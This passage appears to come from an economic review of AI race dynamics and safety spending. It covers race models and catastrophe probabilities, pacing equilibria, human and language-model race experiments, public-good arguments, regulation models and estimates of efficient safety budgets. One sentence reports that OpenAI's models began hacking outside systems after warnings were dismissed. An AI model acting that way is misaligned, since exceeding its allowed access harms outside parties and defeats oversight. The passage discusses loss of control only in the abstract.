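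The table shows what happens when one or both of these forces are absent. The 37-month figure is calculated from Gan's formula for arrival dates.

| Case | Hurdle, per month | Compute for capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Racing | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest only: each developer counts all the hazard it causes | 2.75% | 3.1% | About 37 months | 33% |
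| Hazard externality only: speed doesn't affect the prize | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule in the last row would almost completely halt capability research. A milder rule that delayed the end of the takeoff period by at most a year would allow 7.7% of compute for capability research, and the probability of catastrophe would still be 47%.

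### How much of the risk comes from the contest

The common rule lowers the probability of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. The share of this reduction attributed to the contest to lead the market depends on whether the contest or the hazard externality is counted first.

The probability falls from 75% to 6% if the contest is removed and developers count all the hazard they cause. The contest's share of that drop depends on which change comes first. Removing the contest first lowers the probability to 12%, which is 91% of the drop. If developers first count all the hazard, the probability falls to 33%, and removing the contest accounts for only the remaining 39% of the drop. The average of the two shares is 65%.

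The order in which the two forces are removed matters because their effects multiply. Competition adds 2.5% to a developer's own cost of delay, which adds 7.5% to the hurdle only because the developer counts a third of the benefit. Removing either force therefore also removes much of the other's effect. Nothing about the industry makes one order correct, and averaging the two is only a convention.

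The result also depends on how dangerous a full-speed race is. Gan repeats the calculation with a starting risk of 25%:

| Contest's share of the gap | 75% starting risk | 25% starting risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contest removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Contest removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average | 65% | 44% |

At a starting risk of 25%, a common rule lowers the probability of catastrophe to 3.8%, and the hazard externality explains more of the gap on average than the contest does. If the starting risk is below about 12%, developers in the model race at the assumed speed even without a contest, because of discounting and the hazard externality. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5 to 10%. Those surveys didn't ask specifically about a full-speed race, for which the answers would probably be higher, but the medians are low enough to put the contest's role in doubt.

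### What the calibration assumes

The most important inputs are judgments about a scenario. The 18 months, the three companies and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumes that racing developers put half of their compute into capability research, then sets the contest sensitivity so that this share is optimal for them. The 7.5% attributed to the contest is therefore the part that discounting and the hazard externality don't explain.

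Developers could also choose the same 50% research share without competing. They would do so if they believed the risk was about 12% when it was really 75%. They would also do so if they were well informed but impatient, with a discount rate of 2.75% a month (about 33% a year). As with low safety spending, an outsider who saw only the speed of development couldn't tell which explanation was right.

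The results depend heavily on the strength of the contest. If the contest sensitivity is halved, racing developers use 8% of their compute for capability research and the probability of catastrophe is 49%. If it is doubled, they use 95% of their compute for capability research and the probability is 81%. Adding developers has a similar effect, raising that share from 11% with two racing developers to 95% with four or five.

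Safety work gets 5% of compute in every case, so the model explains the speed of development more directly than it explains safety budgets. It can still explain why safety gets a low share of research compute. In the race, that share is 5 parts in 55, or about 9%. Under the common rule it is about 99%, although safety researchers have the same amount of compute in both cases. Competition can therefore lower safety's share just by increasing capability research.

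The hazard externality in this model is also much narrower than the one in the externality account. It covers only the harm a developer does to its rivals, and the common rule is the one that is best for the three developers together. The model leaves out losses to the public and the benefits customers would get from faster progress. The contest's 91% therefore doesn't mean that the externality account explains the other 9%.

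For a pandemic-sized catastrophe, the whole harm was about nine times what a company as valuable as Anthropic could lose. A rough extension of the arithmetic gives a developer that counted all of this harm a hurdle of about 0.9% a month, close to the 0.75% that remains without a contest. Making developers pay for harm to the public might therefore slow a race about as much as ending the contest would.

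### When rivals can hold each other back

In Gan's model, each developer chooses one research share and keeps it, so it can't react if a rival speeds up. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms change speed at any moment. Safety advances at a steady rate, slower than the firms' top speed. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety, both firms face a risk of disaster that can grow as the gap widens.

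Suppose that profits would grow by 10% a year if both firms raced, but by 5% if they went no faster than their safety work allowed. Racing adds five percentage points of growth a year, so the two firms would be better off slowing down if racing carried a constant risk of more than 5% a year.

Each firm must also have a reason not to race ahead. In the pacing strategy that Fudenberg and Koh analyse, a firm that falls behind races until it catches up. A firm that races ahead might therefore gain only a temporary lead, while the danger to both firms rises.

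When the risk is low, only racing is an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm would gain by changing its strategy alone. When the risk is high, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not. At intermediate levels of risk, both are equilibria, and the outcome depends on what the firms expect of each other. Faster safety progress and greater patience among firms favour pacing. Greater danger also favours it, unlike in *Strategic Preemption*, because a firm that pauses can reduce the danger it faces.

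Pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress. A developer's internal models may be well ahead of its released ones, and the longer they stay hidden, the larger a lead it can build before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues, however, found that more information about capabilities can increase the risk. In their model, teams choose a safety level only once, so a team that learns it has a close rival can only cut its safety, but in Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can use the information to match each other's restraint.

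Safety advances in this model without anyone paying for it, so the model doesn't explain safety budgets either.

### Simulated races with people and language models

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people race in pairs. In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round.

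Whoever was ahead at the end won a large prize, and players who tied shared it. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The probability of a setback rose with the proportion of Unsafe moves the winner had made, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), which later gave the same game to language models, lists its payoffs. The prize is 100, and each round pays between 0.6 and 2.4. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, two players who always choose Safe get 59 each, while two who always choose Unsafe can expect about 7 each. But a player who chooses Unsafe once against an opponent who never does wins the whole prize and can expect about 99, even with a 10% chance of losing everything.

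People chose Unsafe in 56% of the first five rounds. Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no significant difference. Players' general attitudes to risk, measured in a separate task, didn't predict their choices either.

The main findings come from exploratory analysis after these predictions failed. Players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so, with odds about 80% higher in the fullest model at its baseline values. The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker. The effect of race position was barely significant in one of the two most detailed models (p = 0.048) and not significant in the other (p = 0.11).

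The setback affected only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment suggests that a contest can produce a lot of risk-taking without any externality. It didn't test what people do when a disaster would affect everyone, and its players were not running companies.

The language models differed widely in how often they chose Unsafe. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose it 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33%, GPT-5.4-nano 54%, and three Gemini models between 73% and 83%. Most of the models tended to repeat a few patterns of play, while people showed many. However, about half of GPT-5.4-nano's games fitted no common pattern.

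Pham and colleagues extended the game to groups of three to five players and again found no common pattern. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when it was leading and 33% when it was last, which fits the idea that falling behind encourages unsafe choices. When its instructions described an executive with a strong taste for risk, it chose Unsafe more often when leading (63%) than when last (50%).

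Some models may not have followed the game. Pham and colleagues checked a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and found that it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. They didn't run this check on the larger models. These results are useful for anyone planning to simulate companies with language models, but they are poor evidence about how companies behave.

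### Slowing alone or together

In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown, "pacing the frontier", that would give safety research and institutions time to catch up. Gan cites Amodei's essay for the objection that a developer that slows its capability research may lose commercial leadership to a rival. According to Fudenberg and Koh, the leaders of other American AI companies, including Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk, soon voiced support for pacing.

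Firms can support common rules out of self-interest. In the University of Chicago article, Bueno de Mesquita points out that firms may want such rules because they relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who think that government intervention would mainly protect the leading firms and their profits.

Gan compares restraint by one developer with the same limit for all three:

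| Limit on compute for capability research | Rivals' share if one developer slows alone | Probability of catastrophe if one slows | Probability of catastrophe if all slow | Part of the common rule's benefit that one developer achieves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

By Gan's formulas, a developer that alone slowed to 0.06% would finish about four years after its rivals, and its chance of winning the prize would fall from 33% to about 1%. It would be more likely to survive, but its expected payoff would fall by about a fifth, while each rival's would more than double. Under a common rule, all three developers would have expected payoffs more than three times as high as in the race.

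Amodei is therefore right that a developer loses by slowing alone. But doing so still lowers the probability of catastrophe by 18 percentage points in this model, which could be well worth the loss to a developer that cared about the public's losses. A better objection is that the model treats all developers as equally careful. If a developer that is more careful than its rivals slows down, it removes less of the danger and makes a less careful company more likely to win.

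Economists also disagree about how rivals would respond to one firm slowing down. The University of Chicago article reports that if one firm can convincingly commit to caution, its competitors should slow down too. Gan finds that rivals respond to a small slowdown by slowing down themselves if the prize is large compared with the rest of a developer's value, and by speeding up if it is small.

A common rule would also need enforcement, because a developer that secretly broke it would gain a lead over those that complied. An American rule wouldn't bind foreign rivals, which Gan's model leaves out. A common rule might also raise competition-law questions, since it would be an agreement among competitors, though one about research rather than prices.

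Open publication could remove the contest without limiting research. If every developer published its capability findings immediately, nobody could get ahead, and in the model, developers would slow to the same pace as under a common rule. Real companies would probably publish late and withhold some findings, which would bring back part of the contest. Foreign rivals could also use whatever they published.

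### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump called the one-page document "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). It requires four layers of oversight: internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The accord has no penalties but leaves open the possibility of later laws. Amodei signed it but called it only "a start".

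The accord could make developers more careful. Basu cites a New York Times report, published the day the accord was signed, that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An independent board committee might have taken such warnings more seriously.

But the accord doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI, so the contest continues. Gan estimates that without such a limit, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54% if every developer raised safety work from 5% to 25% of its compute. Developers would respond by raising capability research from 50% to 75% of their compute, which would cancel part of the benefit. With the same safety work and a common rule on speed, the probability would be about 4%.

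The same thing happens if audits make safety research more productive. With 25% more progress from the same effort, the probability would fall to 63% if developers kept the same speed, but they speed up, so it falls only to 66%.

*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), an article for the libertarian think tank the Cato Institute, calls the accord a positive step in many ways and a path towards self-regulation. Self-regulation would also restrain speed only if developers could see how far their rivals had got, as they can in Fudenberg and Koh's basic model. The accord requires companies to monitor the capabilities of their own models but doesn't require them to publish the audit results.

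## Who profits from safety work

A developer pays for its own safety work, but other people often share the benefits. If it publishes a better way to make models refuse dangerous requests, its rivals can use the method for free, and their users become safer too. Benefits that rivals or the public receive without paying, which economists call spillovers, weaken a developer's incentive to do safety work. Customers can strengthen that incentive, because a business may pay more for a system that follows instructions, refuses abusive requests and doesn't leak data.

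### Safety research as a public good

People can use a public good without leaving less of it for others, and nobody can exclude those who haven't paid. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, gives a stable climate and disease eradication as examples. It distinguishes public goods from club goods, such as satellite networks, which many people can share but whose owners can exclude non-payers.

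Published safety research is close to a public good. Suppose a method for detecting deceptive behaviour in models would cost $30 million to develop and save each of five equal developers $10 million in accidents. The industry would save $50 million for $30 million, but a developer that paid for the research by itself would lose $20 million, so each would rather wait for another to do it. The public might save much more, but no developer includes those savings in its decision.

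A large enough developer might still pay. With 70% of the market, and so 70% of the savings, it would gain $35 million and come out ahead even if every rival copied the method. Blomquist and colleagues use the economist Mancur Olson's term "privileged group" for actors with enough resources and enough to gain to provide a public good whatever others contribute. They apply the term to powerful states, but the arithmetic is the same for companies.

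*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that high upfront costs make the problem worse. A developer must pay for research before it knows whether the method works. It bears the whole loss if the project fails but shares the gain with rivals if it succeeds. The paper adds that economists find spillovers more often from intangible assets, such as algorithms, than from tangible ones, and that safety research produces mostly intangible assets.

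The problem is smaller for research that improves a developer's current products. Companies have put a lot of effort into refining training on human feedback, for example. Exploratory research, such as the search for AI systems that are safe by design or come with mathematical guarantees, is more likely to be neglected. The paper concludes that developers probably do too little of it, but this is an inference from the nature of the research. The paper doesn't measure how much developers do or how much would be best.

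Public grants are the usual remedy, but the compulsory catastrophe insurance that the paper proposes could also help. A single insurer for the leading developers could fund research that reduced the risk for all of them, and no developer could leave the others to pay for it. But the insurer would have little reason to fund a speculative new way of building AI that was unrelated to the systems it insured.

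### What rivals can copy

Rivals can easily copy a published training method or a published test for dangerous abilities, but they gain much less from a developer's own monitoring. When Anthropic's staff read suspicious transcripts, for example, OpenAI's customers don't benefit. Blomquist and colleagues similarly distinguish safety knowledge, which everyone can use at once, from the chips, money and specialists that produce it.

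Monitoring can still protect the public. If a developer stops a user who is planning a cyberattack on a hospital, the patients benefit without paying. But the attacker may switch to a less careful company's model, in which case the developer has paid for monitoring and lost a customer without protecting anyone. A developer that cares about the public therefore has a reason to share its monitoring methods, because its own precautions work better when other companies can stop attackers too.

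Safety methods are harder to share when they also make models more capable. Blomquist and colleagues describe a tension between spreading safety advances and limiting the spread of dangerous capabilities. A developer also has a commercial reason to keep such methods secret, even though sharing them would make its rivals' users safer.

### How customers pay for safety

Safety training inside a paid product is more like a club good, since all customers can benefit from it at once, but only if they pay for access. In Tsoy's model, one provider sells access to several competing firms, such as travel agencies with chatbots. The AI lowers the firms' costs, but its mistakes cost them money through fines or damaged reputations.

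The participants act in this order:

1. The provider chooses how much safety training to do.
2. Each firm negotiates a fee with the provider.
3. Each firm decides how much safety training to add with its own data.
4. The firms compete to sell their services.

With convenient values for the model's two exponents, a firm's cost for each unit it sells is

*a* + *b* / (*k* + √*n*).

Here *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained AI, and *b* measures how expensive its mistakes are. The firm's own safety data is *k*, and the provider's is *n*. The square root is there because general training is less useful for a firm's task than the firm's own data.

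A firm adds data until the next example would cost more than it saved. It therefore aims for a fixed total of *k* + √*n*, which is

√(*b* × *A* / λ),

where λ is the price of data and *A* is how strongly the firm's profit depends on its costs. If the target is 100 and the provider's training is worth 40, each firm adds 60. If the provider's training is worth 70, each firm adds 30.

Competition raises the target because an agency whose chatbot makes fewer mistakes has lower costs and can take customers from other agencies. It counts those customers as a gain, although its competitors lose them. With five firms and a substitutability of 0.5, halfway between unrelated and identical services, *A* is about 2.3 times as large as it would be if the firms and the provider maximised their combined profit. The firms' target is then about 53% above the industry optimum.

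Firms can exceed the industry optimum without exceeding what is best for society, because combined profit leaves out consumers, who benefit when lower costs lead to lower prices. When Tsoy includes this benefit, the best target in the same example is about 3.5% above the one the firms choose. Firms exceed this higher target only when competition is more intense.

Even this standard leaves out consumers' injuries from accidents, which Tsoy adds in an extension. Including them can raise the best level of safety, because training prevents some injuries. But it can also lower that level, because safer AI leads firms to sell more, and every sale carries some risk that training can't remove.

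The provider's incentive is weaker because bargaining leaves part of the savings with the firms. A provider that has half of the bargaining power and charges a subscription fee collects half of the savings. If the firms also do their own training, this provider does only about a quarter of the training that would be best for the industry. In the five-firm example, that share falls to about 18% if fees rise with use.

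Users may be no less safe when the provider does less safety training, because the firms make up the difference until they reach their target. The main loss is duplication, since five agencies each pay for training that the provider could have done once. The agencies would gladly pay the provider to do more, but this doesn't happen when they negotiate fees separately. The product ends up less safe only when the firms do no safety training of their own.

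Moving existing liability from the firms to the provider wouldn't change how much either side invests in safety, because the provider would charge higher fees to cover the damages. Strangers can't protect themselves by renegotiating fees, because they have no contract with the provider.

The model covers only everyday errors, which become predictably rarer with more training and whose costs fall on the firms. A travel agency might pay extra for a chatbot that makes fewer mistakes about refund rules, but it has almost no reason to do so for one that is less likely to help a terrorist start a pandemic. The market could therefore provide the right amount of everyday safety and still provide far too little protection against catastrophes.

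### When a weak safety rule backfires

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) finds that a safety requirement that companies already exceed can make AI less safe. In the paper's model, a developer builds a general-purpose system and a specialist adapts it for a particular field, such as healthcare. The two share the revenue, which rises with the product's safety and performance.

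In the paper's main example, the two companies split the revenue equally, and each company's safety work costs the square of the amount it adds. Without a rule, each adds 0.25, for a total of 0.5. The table shows the level of safety, and each company's revenue from safety minus its cost, under three rules. The figures follow from the paper's formulas.

| Rule | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Total safety | Developer's net gain | Specialist's net gain |
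| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Final product must reach 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Final product must reach 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.06 |
| Developer must reach 0.3 and final product 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

A safety requirement of 0.4 that binds only the specialist reduces safety by a fifth. The developer stops doing safety work because it knows the specialist must reach 0.4 anyway. The specialist is worse off but stays in business because it still profits from the product's performance. A requirement of 0.6 raises safety, but the specialist does all the work. When the rules bind both companies, neither can leave the work to the other, so safety rises and both are better off than without a rule.

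Tsoy finds instead that a minimum standard below the companies' target changes nothing, and a higher one never reduces safety investment, provided the companies stay in the market. Tsoy attributes the difference to the cost formula that Laufer and colleagues use and to their simpler treatment of competition and bargaining. Bargaining is unlikely to be the main reason, since Laufer and colleagues still find that a standard can backfire when the companies negotiate how to divide the revenue.

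The cost formula explains this better. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the specialist's cost depends only on how much safety it adds, so without a rule it adds 0.25 however much the developer has added. If the developer did nothing, total safety would fall to 0.25 and the developer would lose revenue. A weak rule protects the developer from that loss by forcing the specialist to fill most of the gap. In Tsoy's model, the firms aim for a fixed total, so they fill the gap even without a rule. A weak rule doesn't make them add more safety, so it gives the provider no new reason to cut back.

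Which model fits better depends on how business customers respond when a developer does less safety work. A bank with its own engineers and data might do the missing work itself, while a small shop would probably use the chatbot unchanged. Both papers are theoretical, and neither tests its assumption on real companies.

### Safety for customers and safety for outsiders

If customer demand drives safety spending, developers should spend heavily on problems that customers notice and much less on protecting outsiders. The table applies this prediction to four kinds of safety work.

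| Safety work | Who mainly benefits | What rivals can copy | Commercial incentive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reducing false answers | Customers | Published methods | Strong |
| Protecting customers' data | Customers | Published methods, but not the daily work | Strong |
| Blocking help with biological weapons | Outsiders | Published methods, but not the daily work | Weak |
| Exploratory research on controlling future systems | Everyone, including rivals | Most of it, once published | Weak |

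*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* also predicts that developers will put more effort into reducing false answers than into preventing rare catastrophes. False answers discourage businesses from using AI for important work, so a developer that eliminated them would gain a large advantage over its competitors. Preventing a rare catastrophe brings no such reward. As evidence of neglect, the paper cites reports that leading developers rushed tests for dangerous capabilities or ran them only after releasing the models.

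It also cites a survey in which 70% of machine learning experts wanted safety research to have more priority. When the examples of safety research in the question included problems such as biased decisions, about as many respondents wanted more priority, but fewer chose "much more". The paper takes this as a sign that developers especially neglect catastrophic risks. That is thin evidence, because respondents gave opinions about priorities and the survey didn't measure company spending.

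Budgets would be a better test, but none of the measured safety shares, including those from job advertisements, separates work that benefits customers from work that benefits outsiders. Anthropic's 6% probably omits much of both, because it excludes mixed-purpose work and classifiers.

One known cost goes against the prediction. Amodei writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that Anthropic has used classifiers since mid-2025 to detect and block answers that could help someone make a biological weapon. Few customers would notice if the classifiers were removed, yet they account for close to 5% of the cost of running some models for users, which reduces the company's profit margins.

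Running the classifiers is a substantial expense. Serving paying customers took at most 27% of the company's compute in the first half of 2026. If classifiers took 5% of that share, they used up to about 1.4% of the company's total compute, plus a little more for free users. The safety work in the July estimate used roughly 4.4% of the total.

Anthropic also has selfish reasons to run the classifiers, since an attack planned with its model could ruin the company. But Amodei describes the incentives much as the externality account does. Only some of the other developers use similar classifiers, and when Amodei wrote the essay, nothing required a company to keep them. Any developer could cut its costs by removing them, and most of the added risk would fall on other people. Amodei doubts that one company's voluntary restraint can solve this problem.

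A developer could test the prediction by recording whom each safety project mainly protects. If the prediction is right, a developer short of money or chips would first cut the work that protects outsiders and largely keep the work that customers notice.

### Whether safety pays

Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, which might be expected to value safety. PitchBook (2026) put businesses at 80% of its revenue in June, with more than 1,000 of them on contracts worth over $1 million a year. It estimated net revenue retention at 140% or more, meaning that for every $100 a group of customers spent the year before, the same group now spent at least $140, even counting those who left. These figures show that businesses like the product, but they may like it mainly because it writes good code. A better test of whether safety attracts customers would compare sales of two equally capable models with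 different safety records.

The market for AI insurance is more direct evidence of demand, because businesses buy this protection to avoid the cost of AI failures. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* lists several insurers that cover AI risks, including Munich Re and Chubb, and some AI vendors promise to cover certain losses themselves. But the policies cover small and medium-sized accidents with AI products, so they are evidence of demand for everyday safety rather than for preventing catastrophes.

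Reputation gives developers another reason to be careful, although competitors may share much of the damage from one developer's serious accident. Business customers find it hard to judge how safe a complex AI system is, so they may rely on the reputation of the whole industry. A careless company then benefits from its careful competitors' reputation and harms them when it fails.

The paper's main example is nuclear power. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American plant owners faced a public and regulatory backlash whether or not they had been careful. They set up an organisation to inspect one another's plants, and the industry's own insurer later made membership a condition of coverage. This self-regulation worked unusually well, with help from federal regulators who could revoke a plant's licence. But the owners organised it only after the accident had damaged their reputation.

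Safety can also reduce a developer's revenue. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* calls safety central to Anthropic's brand, but advises investors to watch whether stronger safeguards delay products or limit what the company earns from its most capable models.

The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over limits on how it could use Claude. Anthropic sought assurances that the Pentagon wouldn't use the model for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused to accept any restrictions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September 2026. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that a California court had found a parallel designation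 to be unconstitutional retaliation.

*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus lists the Pentagon among the risks to investors. The limits in dispute between the company and the Pentagon would mainly protect people who aren't Anthropic's customers, so the commercial return to safety should be lowest there. The legal dispute doesn't show how much revenue Anthropic lost, and the company's refusal to give way may have attracted other customers.

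Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down costly safety measures in its prospectus. If investors expected those measures to pay for themselves, the company would have had good reason to emphasise them. In his reading, Anthropic will slow its frontier development only if the whole industry does the same.

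## How much safety spending would be efficient

Spending is efficient when the last dollar spent on safety does as much good as the last dollar spent on capabilities. If another dollar of safety work would prevent $3 of harm, and the last dollar of capabilities research brings society $1 of benefit, moving a dollar to safety gains society $2. That is true whether safety started with 5% of the budget or 50%, so the ratio of safety spending to capabilities spending can't by itself prove that a developer spends too little on safety.

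### Why the same 5% can be right or wrong

Suppose a developer has a research budget of $20 billion a year and spends $1 billion of it, or 5%, on safety. Without any safety work, the chance of a catastrophe costing $16 trillion would be 0.1%, so the expected harm would be $16 billion. Assume also that each billion dollars of safety work removes the same fraction of the remaining risk, and that the last dollar of capability research is worth $1 to society.

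| Risk removed by each $1 billion of safety work | Harm prevented by the next dollar | Efficient safety spending | Efficient safety share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6.5% | $1.00 | $1 billion | 5% |
| 63% | $5.90 | $2.8 billion | 14% |
| 98.5% | $1.00 | $1 billion | 5% |

Spending a 5% share on safety is efficient if each billion removes only 6.5% of the remaining risk, because safety work hardly helps. It is also efficient if each billion removes 98.5%, because the first billion removes nearly all of the risk. But if each billion removes 63%, the developer should spend almost three times as much. The 5% share alone therefore doesn't show whether a developer is spending efficiently.

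The efficient share also depends on the benefits of capability research. If the last dollar spent on it brought society $2, for example through better medicines, the efficient share in the middle row would fall from 14% to 10%.

### Jones's estimate for the whole economy

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, estimates the efficient amount for a whole society rather than for one developer. In the model, people divide their income between consumption and reducing the risk that AI causes human extinction. The danger comes once, after about ten years. The best share of income to spend on reducing it, *s*, satisfies

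*s* / (1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *V*.

Here *δ* is the probability of extinction, and *V* is the value of a person's remaining life divided by a year's consumption. *η* is the effectiveness of spending, the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%.

US government agencies value a life at about $10 million, which is roughly 180 times the average person's yearly consumption of $56,000. With a 1% risk and a cautious *η* of 0.01, the right-hand side is 1.8%, so society should spend almost 1.8% of its income on reducing the risk.

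Both *η* and *δ* change as spending rises, so Jones also solves a fuller version. Its baseline assumes that the risk is 1% without any spending, that money can remove at most half of it, and that spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The best amount is then 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years. Changing one input at a time gives these results:

| Input, with its baseline value | Lower value and result | Higher value and result |
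| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk without spending (1%) | 0.5%: 8.3% of GDP | 2%: 23.2% of GDP |
| Part of the risk that money can remove (50%) | 20%: 5.9% | 80%: 20.8% |
| Part of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove (50%) | 20%: 7.2% | 80%: 12.5% |
| Value of a life ($10 million) | $5 million: 8.3% | $15 million: 20.2% |
| Years until the danger arrives (10) | 5 years: 16.9% | 20 years: 10.2% |

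The largest single change comes from a moral judgment that the table leaves out, which is whether to count future generations. The baseline counts only people alive today, and adding one future generation of the same size raises optimal spending from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP. Among the factual inputs, the size of the risk and the share of it that spending can remove matter most. Each moves the result by 14.9 percentage points over the range that Jones tries. Halving either one has the same effect because they enter the equation only as a product.

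The best amount of spending is lower if the spending is either less or more effective than in the baseline, for the same reasons that a 5% share could be efficient in two opposite cases.

Jones also ran ten million simulations with inputs drawn at random, including a risk between 0% and 2%. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP, and it was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations. In a third it was zero, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. Jones told Gilson (2026) in an interview for Stanford's business school that the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". Gilson gives Jones's minimum as 1% of American GDP, or more than $310 billion a year. That is about 250 times *Safety Spending at Scale*'s upper estimate of spending on all AI safety work in 2025.

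However, the baseline result fails a simple check. With GDP at about $85,000 per person, spending 15.8% of it for ten years would cost each person about $134,000. In return, the risk of extinction would fall from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth only about $33,000 per person at $10 million a life. The cause seems to be that the equation compares the value of the lives saved with the cost of one year's spending, although the spending continues for ten years.

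If the equation counts all ten years and nothing else changes, the risk must be ten times as high to justify the same spending. A 10% risk justifies spending 15.8% of GDP a year, and a 5% risk justifies 8.3%. Jones's minimum of 1% of GDP requires a risk of about 2.6%, and below about 2.4% the best amount to spend is zero. The simulations would also give much lower results, since they assume a risk of at most 2%.

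The case for large spending therefore depends more heavily on the level of risk than Jones's figures suggest. Anyone who accepts AI researchers' median estimates of 5% to 10% should still favour spending at least 8% of GDP. Someone who puts the risk at 1% would spend nothing if they counted only people alive today, but about 2.7% of GDP if they also counted one future generation.

Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more government spending on preventing catastrophes, without appealing to the distant future. The corrected figures support this for AI only if the risk is at least a few percent or safety work is more effective than in Jones's baseline. The second condition is quite possible, since nobody knows how much a year's GDP spent on safety would reduce the risk, and the first few billion dollars could easily do far more good than the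 model implies.

"Spending" in this kind of calculation could include the income a society gives up by developing AI more slowly, as well as money spent on research. Jones compares AI with the COVID-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP to limit a disease that killed around 0.3% of people. Most of that cost was economic activity that didn't happen.

### Taking compute from customers or from research

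Gan studies the narrower question of what a developer should do less of in order to do more safety research. In the model, a developer starts with 50% of its compute in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers, then goes through an 18-month takeoff, as in Gan's model of a race. At this reference split, the probability of losing control of AI is 75%.

A regulator wants to lower the probability of catastrophe without taking too much service away from customers. In the main case, customers can lose up to 11.5% of their services during the takeoff period, or about two months' worth. If the developer takes a constant share of compute from customers, safety research can rise from 5% to 14.8%, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 58%.

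The same sacrifice reduces risk more if it comes early. The best plan Gan finds starts with more than a third of all compute in safety research and returns to 5% halfway through the advance in capabilities. This plan lowers the risk from 75% to 51%. If the starting risk is 25%, the same approach lowers it to 14%. Early findings reduce the danger at every later stage, and customers lose less at the start because the models are weaker and the developer has fewer chips.

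Further sacrifices buy less and less safety:

| Services that customers give up | Probability of catastrophe if only customers give up compute | Probability if capability research can also give up compute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 75% | 75% |
| 11.5% | 51% | 51% |
| 34.5% | 36% | 34% |
| 69.1% | 30% | 21% |

When only customers give up compute, each 1% of services they give up, up to 11.5%, lowers the probability by about two percentage points. Between 34.5% and 69.1%, each further 1% lowers it by less than 0.2 percentage points.

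Gan treats the size of the sacrifice as a policy choice, so the model doesn't give an efficient amount. But Jones's value of a life allows a rough comparison. With a starting risk of only 5%, the early plan lowers the risk to 2.6%. If losing control of AI would kill everyone, that reduction of 2.4 percentage points is worth about $240,000 per person, far more than two months of AI services are worth to almost anyone. On these assumptions, a 5% safety share is much too low.

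Moving a unit of compute to safety research reduces the risk 25% more if the compute comes from capability research than if it comes from serving customers. The added safety research is the same either way, but taking compute from capability research also slows progress, which lowers the risk here as it does in Gan's race. The drawback is that customers wait longer for better models.

Customers may also have to wait longer for more compute, because the developer needs compute for capability research until the takeoff period ends. If customers can immediately use all the freed compute, a delay hurts them a lot, and in the main case it is better to take the extra safety compute from them now. If they can use none of it, a delay hurts them less, and capability research should give up compute too. The better choice changes when customers can use about 63.5% of all compute after the takeoff period.

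Capability research should also contribute in several other cases:

- **Large sacrifices.** As customers lose more compute, each further unit becomes more valuable to them. Once they have given up about 30% of their services, research is the cheaper source even if customers could use all the compute it releases at the end.
- **A large research share.** If capability research takes more than 64% of compute, cutting it by one percentage point causes less delay. At least 73% of Anthropic's compute spending is outside paying customers, so Gan concludes that the company should take extra safety compute from capability research, although its true research share could be below 64%.
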